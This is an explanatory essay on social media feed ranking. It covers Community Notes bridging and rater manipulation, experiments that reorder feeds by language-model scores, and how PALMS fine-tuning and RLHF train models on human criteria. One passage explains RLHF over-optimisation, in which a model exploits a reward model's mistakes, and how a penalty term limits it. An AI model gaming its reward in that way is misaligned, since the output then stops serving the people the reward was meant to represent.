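Mohammadi and colleagues cite a finding that on 91% of posts with proposed notes, no note reached helpful status. Not all of these cases are failures, since some proposed notes are wrong and others argue that the post needs no correction. Two narrower figures are more worrying. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that X never showed 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 American presidential election. ISD sampled popular false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton and found that only 10% received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

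The election figure is what one would expect from the formula. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed all 1.9 million notes rated by March 2025 and compared the algorithm's results with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries. The algorithm found the main political division in these countries and selected notes with support on both sides. Because it requires such support, it left polarising posts without notes more often. They found this pattern in notes about recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The rule makes it hardest to correct false claims that one camp badly wants to believe, which may be the claims that most need correcting.

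There is also little evidence that notes calm the discussion under a post. Mohammadi and colleagues report a study in which anger in the replies rose by 13.2% after a note appeared, and moral outrage by 16%. Some of that anger may be fair, if people have just learned that the author misled them, but a platform that wanted calm replies would need something other than notes.

### How ten people can block a note

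In the example, the 20 people in camp R have as much influence on the intercept as the 80 in camp L. This protects them from being outvoted, but it also makes the system easier to sabotage. Suppose ten of them agree to rate note B as not helpful, whatever they think of it, while the other ten still average 0.7. Camp R's average falls to 0.35. With an overall mean of 0.2, note B's intercept drops from 0.5 to about 0.33, and X no longer displays it. Under a plain average, the same ten people would have lowered the note's score only from 0.7 to 0.63.

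*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the algorithm on simulated raters whose motives the researchers knew. The results could be completely degraded if 5 to 20% of raters were bad, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and how much they favoured their own side. Coordinated raters could suppress all the helpful notes they targeted while leaving other notes almost untouched, which would make the attack hard to spot from the overall figures. The simulation shows that such manipulation is possible, but doesn't measure how often it happens on X.

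X has responded by comparing a note's score with the score from a random sample of raters, which an organised group would struggle to infiltrate. Community Notes describes this check as applying to notes that are about to earn helpful status, so it should catch a bad note that a group has pushed up. It's less clear how it would rescue a good note that a group has pushed down.

### An experiment with five feeds

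Community Notes applies bridging to corrections. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) describes the design of an experiment that tested how bridging affects people's beliefs when it is used to select the posts themselves. A fuller paper followed in 2026.

First, about 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether all public bathrooms should be gender neutral. The other three were forecasts that could be checked, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Then 1,000 other people rated their belief on each topic from 0 to 100, read three posts about it and rated their belief again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one method of choosing the posts.

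| Ranking | Which three posts the reader saw |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | The most upvotes and downvotes combined |
| Personalised engagement | The most upvotes from the reader's own political side |
| Bridging | The most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | The most upvotes from the other side plus "passes" from the reader's own |

The last ranking aims to improve a group's collective accuracy by showing people good points that their own side tends to skip.

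For the opinion topics, the researchers measured consensus in random groups of 100 participants as

change in variance = variance of beliefs afterwards − variance of beliefs before

so a negative number means that beliefs moved closer together. For the forecasts, they measured how far the group's average belief, and each person's own, was from the truth.

In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, personalised engagement left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking, even though they rated their feeds as more insightful. It probably had this effect because people had a 57% chance of upvoting a post that matched their existing belief and a 24% chance otherwise, so a feed built from their own side's upvotes mostly repeated what they already thought.

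Bridging increased consensus on some topics, but the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports only "partial support" for the hypothesis. The intelligence-based ranking also got partial support for its effect on accuracy, and neither method was best on every topic.

The experiment used a crude form of bridging. Under a rule based only on the ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes, a post with three upvotes from each side would rank above one with 200 from liberals and 150 from conservatives. Community Notes would probably put the more popular post first. Each feed also had only three posts, and participants didn't talk to each other.

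A bigger difficulty is that Ovadya and Thorburn want bridging to help people understand and trust each other while they continue to disagree, rather than to bring them to consensus. A feed could increase understanding and trust without changing the variance. Even measures of hostility can move in opposite directions. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced dislike of the other party's supporters but increased support for political violence against them.

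### Agreement and truth

Two camps can agree on something false. Burton and colleagues give the example of a society trying to predict whether the sea will rise by more than 0.3 metres by 2100, where a shared belief doesn't help if it is wrong. Suppose the right answer is "yes", which counts as 100, and two people move from 20 and 80 to 50 each. They now agree perfectly, but their average is still 50, as far from the right answer as before.

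Defenders of Community Notes can answer that its judgements largely match those of professional fact-checkers, as Mohammadi and colleagues report. Contributors also rely on fact-checkers, and one in twenty notes cites them directly. This is decent evidence that the displayed notes are accurate. It is much less useful for assessing the accurate notes that X never displays, and the election figures on those are discouraging. Bridging looks like a reasonable filter against bad corrections, but a platform that needs false claims corrected quickly can't rely on it alone.

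### One line through many disputes

The formula gives each rater one factor, which places everyone on a single line. That line may not represent the disagreement in a town's dispute over a street. For example, disabled residents and cyclists may vote for the same party but disagree about the parking bays. A note could then count as bridging because it won support from left and right, even if no disabled person approved of it.

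Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results partly answer this objection, since a single line did capture the main political division in the countries they studied. The separate topic models also help, because they can give a rater one position on immigration and another on war. Giving every rater several factors would be more realistic, but most people rate few notes and most notes get few ratings, so the values of the extra factors would often be guesses.

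### Would cat videos win?

Almost everyone likes cat videos, whatever their politics. Ovadya and Thorburn admit that promoting them would increase diverse approval without improving political discussion. Community Notes largely avoids this problem because contributors judge whether a note adds useful context to a particular post, but an ordinary feed has no such safeguard. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) mentions a test in which X highlighted posts that were popular among users who normally disagree, and the experimental "Diverse Approval" feed works on a similar principle.

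The engineer could limit the bridging score to posts about politics or combine it with a score for substance, but would then have to define politics or substance. Researchers have also trained language models to write statements that opposing groups can accept, and blandness is an equally obvious risk there.

Mouffe's followers would object even if the winning posts were serious. They value open conflict between adversaries, and the angry post about the clinic would probably do badly with the councillors' supporters because of the word "coward". Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging should improve conflict rather than remove it, and that people can approve of a post they disagree with. Whether they do depends on what they are asked, since an opponent can more easily say yes to "Is this worth reading?" than to "Do you like this?"

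### People outside both camps

Ovadya and Thorburn's most serious objection to their own idea is that left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. Averaging users' wishes put the polite reply about people born abroad near the top of the feed, and bridging can do the same. Suppose the platform ranks ordinary posts with the Community Notes formula, and each camp rates the reply 0.9 on average. Ten residents born abroad rate it 0. The model places these residents at position 0 because they belong to neither camp. With the same simplifications as before, the best fit lowers the reply's intercept from 0.9 to about 0.78, which is still higher than note B's 0.7.

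The twenty opponents of the closure could stop note A because the model classed them as a camp. The ten residents have no such power, because their objection doesn't match the division among everyone else. A platform could treat them as a third camp and require their approval too, but it would have to know in advance which groups to protect, and each added group would make it harder for any post to qualify.

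Ovadya and Thorburn suggest limiting the kinds of bridging that a system should encourage. Before counting votes on the reply about people born abroad, for example, a platform could check it against a rule that bars denying a group equal standing. The platform would need a written definition of what breaks the rule and a way to check millions of posts against it.

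## Can a language model score posts against a written definition, and does ranking by the score help?

A language model can score millions of posts against a written rule, such as a ban on posts that deny a group equal standing. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) used one to score posts for attitudes that threaten democracy, and reordered a political feed by the scores. They call the method a "societal objective function", meaning an objective function built from a concept that social scientists have already defined and measured.

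### From a survey to a prompt

Jia and colleagues borrowed their construct from a study in which political scientists tested 25 ways of reducing anti-democratic attitudes on 32,059 Americans. It has eight parts:

- dislike of the other party's supporters (partisan animosity)
- willingness to break democratic rules to help one's own side (undemocratic practices)
- approval of violence against political opponents
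- readiness to vote for candidates who break democratic rules
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to mix with the other party's supporters (social distance)
- biased judgement of politically charged facts

The original study asked people about their attitudes, such as how warmly they felt towards the other party. Posts don't have attitudes, so Jia and colleagues rated how much each post would promote each attitude in its readers. This is a new construct, and the survey's good record of measuring people's attitudes doesn't show that anyone can measure it.

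Two of the researchers wrote a codebook for rating posts from 1 to 3 on each of eight attitudes. For partisan animosity, they looked for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post gets 1 if it has neither, 2 if it has one, and 3 if it has both. The post's score is the sum of its ratings, from 8 to 24, and the feed puts the posts with the highest scores at the bottom.

Name-calling and emotion also affect the rating for undemocratic practices, so the score partly measures tone, as the courtesy team's score does. To get a 3, a post has to support such a practice, call people names and be emotional or exaggerated. A post that supports no such practice still gets a 2 if it is insulting or emotional. The angry post about the closed street would get a 2, although it threatens the councillors only with an election. A calm post saying "The council should ignore the court's ruling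 on the street" would support an undemocratic practice, but none of the three ratings fits it, because it contains no insults or emotion.

### Does the model agree with people?

The researchers gave the codebook to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, as a set of prompts. They compared its scores with their own on 200 Facebook posts that they had kept aside while writing the prompts. Spearman's rho, which measures how far two sets of scores put items in the same order, was 0.75. When no scores are tied,

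rho = 1 − 6 × Σ(difference in rank)² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of posts. Suppose people rank five posts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four posts are out by one place, so the sum is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. The real agreement was slightly worse than that.

GPT-4 did much worse on some individual attitudes. People gave 99% of the test posts a 1 for supporting undemocratic practices, but GPT-4 matched the human rating on only 72.5% of posts, so a program that always answered 1 would have done better. The odd rule about insults may be part of the reason, if GPT-4 applied it literally and the human coders didn't. GPT-4's overall ranking was still close to the human one because the order depended mostly on other attitudes, such as partisan animosity.

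### Sixty political posts

Before using the model, Jia and colleagues tested their manual scores on 1,380 Democrats and Republicans in March 2023. Most participants read 60 real political posts on a mock site called PolitiFeed, while one group read nothing. Everyone then rated how warmly they felt toward the other party's supporters from 0 to 100, and the researchers reversed the scale so that higher numbers meant more animosity.

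| Feed | Animosity compared with a feed ranked by engagement |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring posts at the bottom | −4.97 |
| High-scoring posts replaced by better ones | −4.48 |
| High-scoring posts hidden behind a warning | −3.21 (not significant) |
| Newest posts first | −4.82 |
| Balanced between left and right | −0.95 (not significant) |
| No feed at all | −8.07 |

For the reordered feed, the effect size was d = 0.25. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations (SD):

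d = (average of one group − average of the other) / SD

Jia and colleagues ran the follow-up experiment in June 2023 with 558 new participants, this time using GPT-4's scores. Average animosity was 74.8 after the engagement feed and 69.3 after the feed that GPT-4 had scored. The standard deviation was about 21, so the 5.5-point difference is about 0.26 standard deviations (the paper gives d = 0.25), which is a small effect. If someone picked a person at random from each group, the reader of the GPT-4 feed would be less hostile about 57% of the time.

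The repeat was worth doing because the first experiment had 21 pairs of feeds to compare, and about one comparison in twenty looks significant by chance. But the reordered feed in that experiment did no better than showing the newest posts first, which requires no codebook or model. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices. People who saw the warnings were more likely to feel that the site threatened free speech.

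### Reordering real feeds on X

PolitiFeed showed people a purely political feed, and only once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared in *Science* in 2025) tested the same eight attitudes on people's own X feeds. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their feed as it loaded. The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers did not change the feeds for the first three.

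They simplified the scoring to keep it fast. A small classifier picked out the political posts, and GPT-3.5 then answered yes or no for each of the eight attitudes. A post with at least four yeses counted as anti-democratic. About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds, or roughly a tenth of all posts, met this threshold.

Piccardi and colleagues found that animosity, distrust, social distance and biased judgement tend to occur together in posts, as do support for undemocratic practices, violence and undemocratic candidates. Under the rule of four, a hostile, one-sided post can therefore qualify on the first group alone, but a post that meets all three criteria in the second group still needs another yes. The definition of biased judgement is also broad. GPT-3.5's instructions included posts that discuss a controversial issue from a political stance, so the angry post about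 the street could plausibly qualify.

One group of participants had such posts moved far down their feeds. Each post dropped by its position times its score times ten, so a post in fifth place with four yeses dropped 200 places. The typical participant saw 94 posts a day, so would probably never reach it. In a parallel experiment, another group got extra anti-democratic posts, taken from the feeds of participants with the same politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

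The table shows the effects on 0 to 100 scales, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each interval is the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Fewer anti-democratic posts | More anti-democratic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, measured in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
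| Anger, measured in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, measured in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

Both intervals in the first row come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny. But the two experiments moved warmth in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which makes a fluke less likely. Most participants also said they noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects on anger and sadness had faded by the final survey.

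Piccardi and colleagues detected no change in visits, time spent, reposts or likes. However, people who saw fewer anti-democratic posts spent 42 minutes a day on X, compared with 47 in their control group. The experiment was too small to tell whether this 10% difference, which would matter to a platform, was real.

### Two rankings built on Perspective

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test. They held a competition for ranking algorithms, judged by experts, and tested three of the entries along with two algorithms of their own. Their browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people who used these sites on a computer. The experiment ran for about six months around the 2024 American presidential election and had 9,386 participants, including a control group.

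The team's own two rankings used the experimental bridging attributes that Jigsaw had added to Perspective. Jigsaw trained a language model on human ratings of 11,973 online comments to recognise seven constructive qualities: affinity, compassion, curiosity, nuance, personal stories, reasoning and respect. The researchers dropped nuance after finding that its score mostly reflected comment length. The first ranking, Uprank Bridging, sorted posts by the average of the other six scores.

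The second ranking, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracted points:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

The persuasion score averages scores for fearmongering, stereotyping, and a combination of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. The toxicity term averages Perspective's scores for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity, and it has the known flaws of such scores.

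Suppose the angry post about the street gets 0.9 for personal story, 0.6 for reasoning, 0.6 for compassion and 0 for the other three qualities. Its bridging average is 0.35. The reply that says sorry, disagrees and wishes everyone a lovely day gets 0.9 for respect, 0.3 for affinity and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.2. The first ranking puts the angry post higher. The second ranking also subtracts half of each post's persuasion and toxicity averages. If those are 0.3 and 0.4 for the angry post, its score falls to 0.35 − 0.15 − 0.2 = 0. The polite reply has nothing subtracted, so it ranks higher. Choosing between the rankings resembles the argument between the reasons team and the courtesy team.

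### Five rankings over six months

The other three rankings added posts that the platform had not selected. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that GPT-4o judged ideologically surprising, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a smaller model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. Add News inserted articles from 95 reliable outlets with varied political leanings, which made up at most 15% of the feed.

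The table compares each ranking with the platforms' own. The polarization and experience columns are in standard deviations, and † marks effects significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experience | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† |
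| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 |

Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes and planned to judge them mainly by pooling the five rankings. The polarization index combines how much warmer people feel towards their own party than the other with how much more comfortable they are having friends from their own party. With the rankings pooled, the index fell by 0.027 SD (95% interval from about −0.05 to just below zero). The gap in warmth narrowed by 1.5 degrees on the 100-point scale, which is not statistically significant on its own by the usual standard (interval from about −3.0 to +0.1).

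People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD). They were asked whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that was bad for the world or affected them badly. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing and that posts contradicting people's expectations can be unpleasant. Some of the inserted posts replaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow.

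In the pooled estimates, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The team doesn't know why X was different. The pooled figures may not cover all five rankings, because they nearly match those for the two Perspective rankings combined, and the five separate estimates for X average only about 0.13. None of the changes was large, and most of the rankings don't seem to have reduced time spent on X.

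The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, understanding of the other side's point of view, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news, which even Add News did not improve. The researchers report a rise in trust in other people, but the printed question runs from 0 for "Most people can be trusted" to 100 for "You can't be too careful", and they don't mention reversing the answers. If they didn't reverse them, the rise would mean less trust.

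The table is a poor guide to which ranking is best. Only two of the five significantly reduced polarization, and Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that the experiment was too small to tell them apart from the others. Diverse Approval had the weakest effect on polarization, but this is limited evidence against bridging. It relied on a model's predictions of what the two sides would approve of, which nobody systematically checked, whereas Community Notes uses ratings from actual people.

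### Why did Meta's experiments find nothing?

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and outside academics ran several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. They put some users on chronological feeds, removed reshared posts for others, and reduced posts from like-minded sources for a third group. Stray and colleagues report that none of these changes affected polarization.

The simplest explanation for the difference is that Meta tested different changes, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team considers it the most likely. A chronological feed still contains every insult that a user's friends post, and a post from the other political side may be contemptuous. The newer experiments selected posts by their content.

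Another reason, according to Jia and colleagues, may be that their participants read only political posts and answered the survey right afterwards. By one estimate they cite, about 2% of posts on Facebook are political. Their chronological feed reduced animosity about as much as their best ranking did, but chronological feeds on the real Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect. This discrepancy is a good reason to give the experiments on real feeds more weight than PolitiFeed.

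The results may also conflict less than they seem to. The drop of 0.027 SD is within the small range of effects that Cunningham and colleagues gave for even large changes to ranking. An experiment can easily miss an effect this small, so Meta's experiments may have had either no effect or one too small to detect.

### Was it the hostility or just the politics?

Piccardi and colleagues randomly assigned people to see fewer anti-democratic posts, so they have good evidence that the change in the feed made people feel warmer towards their political opponents. It is less clear whether those posts mattered because they were anti-democratic or because they were political. When the extension pushed down a tenth of someone's feed, all of it political, the posts that moved up were mostly about other things. People may have felt warmer simply because they had read less about politics. A third group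 that had the same number of ordinary political posts pushed down would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Other results count against this explanation. Every PolitiFeed reader saw only political posts, and the order still made a difference. Add News put more public affairs content into people's feeds, and polarization fell. Piccardi and colleagues also found that people felt colder towards the other party by the end if more of the political posts they had seen expressed partisan animosity, opposition to cooperation or biased judgement. But this comparison wasn't randomized, so people whose feeds contain a lot of animosity may differ in other ways too.

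The experiments give less support to the score as a measure of anti-democratic influence. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants about the seven other attitudes they had used to score posts, and none changed significantly after they corrected for the number of tests. On this evidence, the score identifies posts that make people dislike their opponents. Researchers still don't know whether the same posts make anyone more willing to ignore a court or excuse violence. An engineer who wants to reduce hostility could reasonably use the score, but "hostility score" would be a more accurate name for it.

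### Does disliking opponents harm democracy?

Many political scientists treat affective polarization as a danger to democracy. Stray and colleagues cite research that links it to political intolerance, weaker support for democratic norms and difficulty in reaching compromises. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood question this view in their 2023 paper *Does affective polarization undermine democratic norms or accountability? Maybe not*. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that these and other researchers have found limited evidence linking affective polarization to support for undemocratic norms or political violence.

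The dispute is over whether hostility causes contempt for democratic rules or only accompanies it. A frightening election could produce both, in which case a calmer feed might reduce the hostility without reducing the contempt.

So far, the ranking experiments fit the doubters' view. Hostility fell in all three projects, but those that measured support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence detected no change in it. Results were similar in the study that supplied the eight attitudes, where almost all of the 25 interventions reduced partisan animosity but only some reduced support for undemocratic practices and violence.

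People who think hostility does matter can reply that these experiments changed it too little to test its link to support for violence. If a one-SD fall in polarization lowered support for violence by one SD, the five rankings would have lowered that support by only 0.027 SD. The standard error of that estimate was 0.018 SD, so the experiments would probably have missed even this implausibly strong effect. The actual estimate was a rise of 0.020 SD, which is also too small to distinguish from zero. The null result is therefore weak evidence against a link.

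Another reply is that mutual dislike is bad for public discussion even if it doesn't harm elections or courts. People who despise each other are less likely to listen or look for a compromise. This seems plausible and is closer to what the engineer cares about.

### Is a warmer feeling a healthier discussion?

None of the three projects has yet shown that people argued better. Piccardi and colleagues counted posts and replies but did not judge their quality. Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote during the experiment, but had not analysed any of the text at the time of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge announcement. They plan to report how toxic the posts and comments were, though a toxicity score would not satisfy the reasons team.

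The polarization index can also improve for reasons that have little to do with discussion. In the Challenge, about half of the fall seems to have come from people warming to the other party and half from people cooling towards their own, though neither change was statistically significant on its own. If a feed disgusts someone with politics, and her rating of her own party drops from 80 to 50 while her rating of the other drops from 40 to 30, the gap shrinks from 40 to 20, which counts as a large improvement on the index.

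Mouffe's followers have another reason to distrust the index, because a resident can dislike every supporter of the street closure and still accept their right to campaign for it. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it, and they cite agonistic theory in support. But dislike was the only measure of conflict between the parties that clearly changed in their experiment, and some people would object that reducing dislike is itself a political aim.

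### How small is 1.5 degrees?

Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-degree reduction in affective polarization as reversing two and a half years of growth, because it has grown in the United States by about 0.6 degrees a year over the last four decades. The average gap in their sample was 40 degrees, so the reduction was less than 4%.

They compare this 1.5-degree narrowing of the gap in warmth between the parties with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, but that figure is a gain in warmth towards the other party alone. If warmth towards each party changed by the same amount, warmth towards the other party rose by only about 0.7 degrees.

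One-off attempts to reduce polarization, such as watching a video or talking to someone from the other party, have a larger effect, 5.4 degrees on average, but it tends to wear off, and somebody has to organise each conversation. A platform can apply a ranking to all its users and leave it on. The Challenge ran long enough for most of the novelty to fade, so its small effect may well last as long as the ranking stays on.

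The effect might also have been larger if the extension had reached more of what people saw. It worked only on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. It recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites combined, while half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. For them, the experiment changed perhaps a tenth or less of what they saw.

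The results for Facebook and Reddit alone are uncertain, because polarization fell by only 0.015 SD among participants who had not used X before the experiment, which was not significant. Many participants also dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week, and about half of those answered a later survey. The researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups, so the comparison is probably fair, but the people who stayed may not be typical users.

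### If everyone's feed changed

Both field experiments, like the earlier ones, changed only scattered individuals' feeds. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, partly because people who become less polarized tend to share polarizing material less often, so their friends would see less of it. Politicians and journalists would also have less reason to write insults.

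This is reasonable, but no one has tested it with these rankings. The same incentives could also hurt the platform, because some writers would make up stories, such as one about a sick mother, to score higher on compassion and personal stories. In these experiments, hardly anyone outside the research teams had a reason to do this.

Several members of the Challenge team are now working on GreenEarth, a project to build open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps. GreenEarth should show whether people choose such a feed and keep using it. But the people who choose it will probably already want calmer politics, and most of the posts they see will still come from writers competing for attention in other feeds.

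## How is a language model trained to meet criteria that people wrote?

The ranking experiments sorted posts that people had already written. The engineer may also want a language model to write about the closed street, for example when a resident asks whether the council should let cars back in. Sorting doesn't help here because the answer doesn't exist until the model writes it. She has to change the model so that its answers tend to meet her criteria.

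In 2021 and 2022, developers trained language models to meet people's criteria by showing them good answers, asking people to compare the models' answers, and writing rules for people or another model to apply. Since 2025, researchers have also trained models on rubrics, lists of written criteria that are often weighted. All of these methods require somebody to decide what a good answer is, but people express that decision differently in each.

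### Eighty questions and answers

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already reflects values in its training text. More than 93% of the training text for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was in English, the first language of about 5% of people. Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, gave GPT-3 texts from several countries and found that its output sometimes replaced the values in a text with ones closer to dominant opinion in the United States. The study was exploratory, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

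OpenAI had already funded an attempt to give GPT-3 values that somebody had chosen on purpose. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, describe seven steps:

1. Choose the topics. They picked eight, including health, relationships, terrorism and political opinion.
2. Describe the behaviour wanted on each topic. On political opinion, the model should be nonpartisan except where human rights or the law are at stake, and should oppose interference with democratic processes.
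3. Write questions. They wrote 80, of which 70 covered broad subjects such as history and science, and 10 covered topics on which GPT-3 had done badly at first.
4. Write answers that fit the positions. A professional writer produced them, at 40 to 340 words each.
5. Fine-tune the model on the questions and answers.
6. Test it on new questions. They used five per topic and took three answers to each from every model.
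7. Repeat, adding examples where the model is still weak. They did one round of this.

One of the 80 questions was "What makes a person beautiful?" The position statement for that topic called for treating beauty as subjective, and the writer's answer explained that standards differ between people, cultures and generations. The model saw only the question and the answer, so it had to learn the position from examples. The quality of the writing also affected the results. In a first attempt, one of the researchers wrote the answers herself, and the fine-tuned model's output was as poor as her samples and tended to be more biased.

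Fine-tuning on any good prose might have improved GPT-3, so Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned control models on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia, with the same spread of lengths as the 80 answers. Perspective's toxicity scores for the control models fell between those for the original models and those for the models fine-tuned on the answers.

Three people then rated how well each answer fitted the position statement on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written the answer. The table shows the average ratings for the largest model.

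| Topic | Original GPT-3 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

An average gain of about one point from 80 examples is impressive, and the model lost very little of its ability at tasks such as arithmetic and trivia. Its score on politics was still well below 5. When asked how to "correct" electoral votes so that the right person wins, the fine-tuned model explained that no such procedure exists, but it didn't oppose interfering with the count, although the position statement required it to.

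The control models were trained on snippets from books, not answers to questions, so the fine-tuned model may have done better partly because it had learned to answer questions in a calm, encyclopaedic style. Training the control models on 80 well-written answers with no particular stance would have been a harder test. The ratings also measured only how well answers fit Solaiman and Dennison's positions, which they describe as coming from a US cultural lens.

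### Bigger models and new biases

Solaiman and Dennison repeated the process on eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, and the ratings improved as the models grew. Fine-tuning moved the largest model from the worst average toxicity score to the best. The researchers suggest that developers will need fewer examples as models get larger.

A possible reason is that 34 of the 40 test questions had no close match among the 80. Solaiman and Dennison speculate that the model was drawing on text in its original training data that showed the desired behaviour. If so, the 80 answers taught the model which of its existing behaviours to use. This would explain why 80 were enough, but it also suggests that the method will work worst for cultures that the training data hardly covers, a limitation they acknowledge. They add that the method could in theory teach a model nearly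 any position, so an engineer with bad intentions could use it just as easily.

The fine-tuned models also picked up new biases. Solaiman and Dennison had the models complete phrases such as "She was very" hundreds of times and found the most common descriptive word. For women, the top word from one of the original models was an insult, while the top word from one of the fine-tuned models was "Tomboy". For Muslims, the largest model's top word changed from "Brotherhood", which Solaiman and Dennison interpreted as a reference to Islamism, to "Heterosexual". The top word is a noisy measure, so one odd result doesn't prove much. The position statements opposed stereotypes in general, but no set of 80 answers could cover every stereotype.

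### Asking people which answer is better

People can often recognise a better answer more easily than they can write one, and developers can collect far more comparisons than written answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used such comparisons. People picked the best of four pieces of text, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which scores outputs. They then trained a language model to produce text that scored well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

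They began with demonstrations, as in PALMS, but with about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 other prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the researchers trained it by making this number as small as possible:

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

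Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the preferred answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person would prefer it, and the loss for that pair is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the prediction is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and a score of 3 doesn't mean that an answer is good.

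In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make the following as large as possible:

objective = average of [r(x, y) − β log(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x))] + γ × average of log π_new(ordinary text)

- π_new(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x.
- π_old(y | x) is the same probability for the model as it was after the demonstrations.
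- β sets how much the model pays for drifting away from its old self.
- γ sets how much weight goes on still predicting ordinary text well. Without this term the model got worse at some standard tasks, such as translation.

Suppose the reward model scores a gushingly polite answer about the street at 2.0 and a plain one at 1.5. If the new model is 20 times as likely as the old one to write the polite answer, and β is 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × log 20, or about 0.6, which lowers the polite answer's score to 1.4. The two models are equally likely to write the plain answer, so its score stays at 1.5. The penalty limits over-optimisation, in which the new model exploits the reward model's mistakes.

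### Whose preferences did InstructGPT learn?

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but more toxic text when prompted to be as biased as possible. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests for bias.

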